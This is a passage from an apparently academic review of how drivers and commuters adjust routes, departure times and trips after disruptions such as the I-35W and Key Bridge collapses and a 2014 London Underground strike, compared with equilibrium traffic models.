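Information can also help travellers in such experiments. Lu, Gao and colleagues studied a network of three routes with a possible incident on one of them, and found that real-time information shortened travel times and made them more reliable. The benefit shrank when participants could also see how they would have fared on other routes. In a follow-up, 90% of participants chose paths on which they would receive information. These results do not contradict the paradox, which the theory predicts only for certain networks and travel times.

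### Drivers who learn to value reliability

Laboratory payments largely fix what a trip costs a participant, whereas drivers in real cars decide for themselves how much an unreliable trip bothers them. *Empirical Study of Effect of Dynamic Travel Time Information on Driver Route Choice Behavior* (Wang and Rakha, 2020) reports a real-world experiment in which inexperienced drivers were more attracted to a faster but less reliable route. As they gained experience, they became more willing to take the slower, more reliable one.

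This is evidence that travellers don't simply minimise expected travel time, but it isn't evidence against equilibrium, since the cost function can include risk. However, the weight travellers give to risk may change as they learn, and traffic would then shift even if nobody revised their estimate of average travel times.

Information may affect attitudes to risk as well as beliefs. In the laboratory experiment in *Which road do I take?*, participants repeatedly chose between two routes over a long series of trials. Real-time information helped them learn faster, but it also made them more willing to take risks in the short run. Participants without this information relied mostly on recent results, whereas a Bayesian learning about a fixed state would give old and new observations the same weight if they were equally informative.

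A model that assumes information only changes drivers' beliefs could therefore misjudge how they respond to it. Wang and Rakha also found that the effect of information varied widely between drivers and between trips, so a single weight on risk is at best an average across them.

### Minneapolis after the bridge collapse

The I-35W bridge in Minneapolis carried about 140,000 vehicle trips a day across the Mississippi until it collapsed on 1 August 2007. In *Traffic Flow and Road User Impacts of the Collapse of the I-35W*, Zhu and Levinson (2010) used traffic counts, surveys, and GPS records from around the time the replacement bridge opened. To study the collapse, they drew five rings around the site and counted vehicles entering each ring by freeway between 6 and 10 a.m. on weekdays.

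| Approximate radius of the ring | Fall in traffic after one week | Traffic stable by |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 miles | 67% | 24 August |
| 2.5 miles | 25% | 28 September |
| 5.5 miles | 6.5% | 24 August |
| 8.5 and 15 miles | None notable | – |

Traffic in the smallest ring settled more than 40% below its old level because the freeway through it no longer crossed the river. Traffic in the next two rings recovered. Counts from 2006 show no similar dip, so the summer holidays do not explain this one.

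After the bridge was lost, drivers at first avoided roads that had room for them. In a Wardrop equilibrium, they would have moved onto those roads until doing so no longer saved time. Drivers soon knew that the bridge was gone, but they could not know how the diverted traffic would spread. The assumption of a settled equilibrium was therefore wrong for the first few weeks, even though there was little doubt about the state of the network.

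A similar but smaller dip occurred near Oakland in April 2007, after a burning tanker lorry destroyed part of a freeway interchange. Zhu and Levinson suggest that drivers avoid the site of an unexpected disruption until it seems less risky. Traffic counts alone cannot show whether these drivers mistakenly expected long delays or were afraid to drive there, which would be a cost that the model leaves out.

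There is some evidence of fear. In a survey of 181 participants in GPS studies, 44% said they worried about driving on bridges or overpasses after the collapse, and 20% said they had worried before it. Participants answered both questions after the collapse, so the 20% figure depends on memory. Only 14% said such worries affected their driving.

### More than a change of route

Zhu and Levinson also handed out 1,000 questionnaires in central Minneapolis and on the nearby university campus and received 141 usable replies. They later ran a web survey across the wider region.

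| Change among people who felt affected | Survey near the bridge (77 people) | Regional web survey (60 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed route | 73% | 45% |
| Changed departure time | 75% | 8% |
| Changed means of transport | 6% | None |

Near the bridge, people changed their departure times as often as their routes. A model with fixed departure times would leave out half of this response. In the same survey, 61% of those affected changed their destination for some trips.

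Bridge counts show a similar pattern. Traffic on the other bridges rose by 94,000 crossings a day, including 41,000 on the parallel I-94 bridge, but total crossings fell by 46,000, or 6.3%. Some of the missing vehicles may have used three other bridges that have no later counts, but the assumption that everyone still makes the same trip fails here. Buses absorbed little of the traffic. A regression estimate put monthly ridership 6.6% higher after the collapse, but public transport accounted for only 2.3% of trips in the region.

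These departures from a model with fixed trips do not show that equilibrium failed, because people who cancel a trip or leave earlier may be responding to the same travel times as those who change route, using choices the model leaves out. Once traffic had settled, an equilibrium model that let demand respond to travel cost was roughly right. Before the replacement bridge opened, such a model estimated that detours cost 71,000 to 220,000 dollars a day. Using speeds measured before and after the opening, Zhu and Levinson estimate that the new bridge saved 3,500 hours a day, worth about 49,000 dollars.

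That saving was only 0.2 to 0.3% of total travel time in the region, and some travellers' trips became slightly slower. The new ten-lane bridge drew traffic from city streets onto freeways and created congestion where they met, so a short trip past the junction could take longer.

### Closures that drivers know about in advance

Announced road works should fit the models better than a sudden collapse, because travellers know the network state in advance and can plan for it. In May 2007, Minnesota closed two miles of Trunk Highway 36, a main road in the suburbs of Minneapolis and Saint Paul, for several months. The state had told drivers about the closure months earlier and suggested a detour. Zhu and Levinson found that traffic fell immediately around the closure and otherwise stayed almost unchanged, with no shock or slow recovery.

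This is consistent with a quick move to a new equilibrium, although the comparison with the bridge is imperfect. Highway 36 was a suburban road with a freeway nearby, so its closure would probably have caused less disruption even without warning.

Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. When Calgary closed its Centre Street Bridge for 14 months, inbound traffic fell by 4.4%, the morning peak moved 15 minutes earlier, and traffic settled quickly. In York, Clegg matched number plates and found that drivers overreacted to road works at first and then settled down. Clegg also reported that individual drivers' routes oscillated. Traffic counts taken in a ring around a closure can miss such changes, because the totals stay the same when two drivers swap routes.

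Drivers again knew in advance that the replacement bridge in Minneapolis would open on 18 September 2008. Traffic on it jumped at once and settled within about a week, but at about 120,000 vehicles a day instead of 140,000. In May 2009 it was still 14% below its level of two years earlier. Traffic across the region had also fallen by 5 to 7% in most of the rings between 2006 and 2008, so the general decline explains only part of the loss.

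Indifference to small time savings, the explanation in Guo and Liu's model, could account for the rest. So could fear, habit, or the job changes and house moves some people had made during the 13 months without a bridge. Indifference, habit and fear would all keep drivers away from a route that is now faster, but drivers who ignore small savings or follow a habit may not be minimising travel time, whereas drivers who are afraid may be minimising a cost that includes fear.

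### London commuters who found a better route

Travellers who have stopped exploring may not know their best route even on a normal day. A strike on the London Underground on 5 and 6 February 2014 closed 171 of its 270 stations for at least part of the time and forced many commuters to travel differently. In *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2015) used travel-card records to follow 18,113 regular commuters from 19 January to 15 February.

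To find out how many commuters kept a new route, the researchers selected people who had made exactly the same morning journey on all ten working days before the strike. They then checked whether these people made a different journey on 14 February, eight days after the strike ended. Some would have done so anyway, so the researchers compared commuters whom the strike had disrupted, identified in several ways, with the rest.

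| Commuters counted as disrupted | Extra share who had switched (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Made a different journey during the strike | 5.4 |
| Usual entry or exit station closed | 2.6 |
| Travel time changed by at least 20% | 1.2 |
| Travel time changed by at least 50% | 1.9 |
| Travel time changed by a factor of at least two | 2.8 |

Larcom and colleagues prefer the first estimate because the other definitions leave some disrupted commuters in the comparison group. But the first definition also counts people who chose to travel differently, and who may be more willing to switch at any time. Commuters could not control station closures, so closures give a safer lower estimate. By either estimate, most disrupted commuters went back to their old journey.

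Travellers who kept their new route after the strike could have used it before. Unless their circumstances changed that week, they had been mistaken about their options, much like the travellers in Wu and Amin's model who never find out that an empty road is clear. The strike is therefore evidence against assuming that travellers know their alternatives, or that a long-standing routine must be an equilibrium with correct beliefs.

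It does not show that the new routes were faster, since a commuter may prefer a route because it is less crowded or passes a good place for breakfast. In the version published in 2017, Larcom and colleagues report that the effect was stronger where the Underground map distorts distances more. This suggests that poor information was a cause, since a simple preference for variety would have no obvious link to the map. They also argue that the time and effort of searching for a better route cannot by themselves explain why people had not found one.

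The University of Cambridge quotes Larcom as concluding that "the net gains came from the disruption itself". This is true only if commuters keep their new routes long enough for small daily savings to outweigh two days of delays, but the data cover only the first six working days after the strike.

### Baltimore after the Key Bridge collapse

Baltimore's Francis Scott Key Bridge carried about 34,000 vehicles a day until a container ship destroyed it on 26 March 2024. The main alternatives were two tunnels under the harbour. Vehicles with certain hazardous loads are banned from the tunnels, so they have fewer routes to choose from than other traffic. An anonymous game can describe each group separately, but it cannot describe both groups as identical players.

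*Beyond the Detour* (2025) measures travel times on 30 major roads in the month after the collapse and in the following autumn and winter, and compares them with earlier periods. In the first month, the average evening peak trip took 2.26 times as long as on empty roads. Congestion increased up to four times as much in the evening as in the morning. Lost capacity alone cannot predict the delay, because the same bridge was missing at both times.

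The effects varied widely between roads at first but became more uniform over the following months. This would happen if drivers gradually left the worst-affected roads for others, as in the models of day-to-day adjustment. Similar effects on separate roads do not establish that traffic reached a Wardrop equilibrium, which requires equal travel times on all used routes between the same two places.

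To estimate how much congestion the collapse caused, *Beyond the Detour* compares roads within 10 miles of the bridge with roads farther away. The two groups had followed similar trends in the four weeks before the collapse. But diverted traffic can reach the distant roads, and the comparison would then understate the total effect.

In *Bridge the Distance*, Yang, Shen and colleagues surveyed local residents and travellers between May and July 2024. Many of the 222 respondents had changed their routes, travel times or working habits, as in Minneapolis. The sample was not random, and 44% of respondents had rarely used the bridge, so the survey is better evidence of how people responded than of how common each response was.

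### Bad weather and navigation apps

The clearest measured response to bad weather is that fewer people travel. The US Federal Highway Administration estimate given earlier is that traffic on main urban roads falls by 15 to 30%. In the snow example with affine travel times, everyone's trip on a snowy day takes 38.3 minutes if all 10 thousand people travel, 34.3 minutes if 15% stay at home, and 30.3 minutes if 30% do. A model with fixed demand would therefore overstate the delay considerably, even if drivers split between the roads exactly as Wardrop's condition requires.

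Drivers also learn about disruptions from sources that no operator controls. In Zhu and Levinson's survey data, 39% of respondents first heard of the Minneapolis bridge collapse from family or friends, as did 58% of those whose travel it affected. Equilibria defined by obedience suit such cases because they can be applied without a full list of the signals drivers receive.

Navigation apps have since become another such source, but their effect on traffic after an incident is difficult to isolate. Yang and colleagues asked people in Baltimore which navigation tools they preferred and how satisfied they were with them, but the answers cannot show how many vehicles an app diverted. The travel times in *Beyond the Detour* come from vehicle and phone GPS data, which show how fast traffic moved but not which drivers were following an app's advice or where they would have gone without it.
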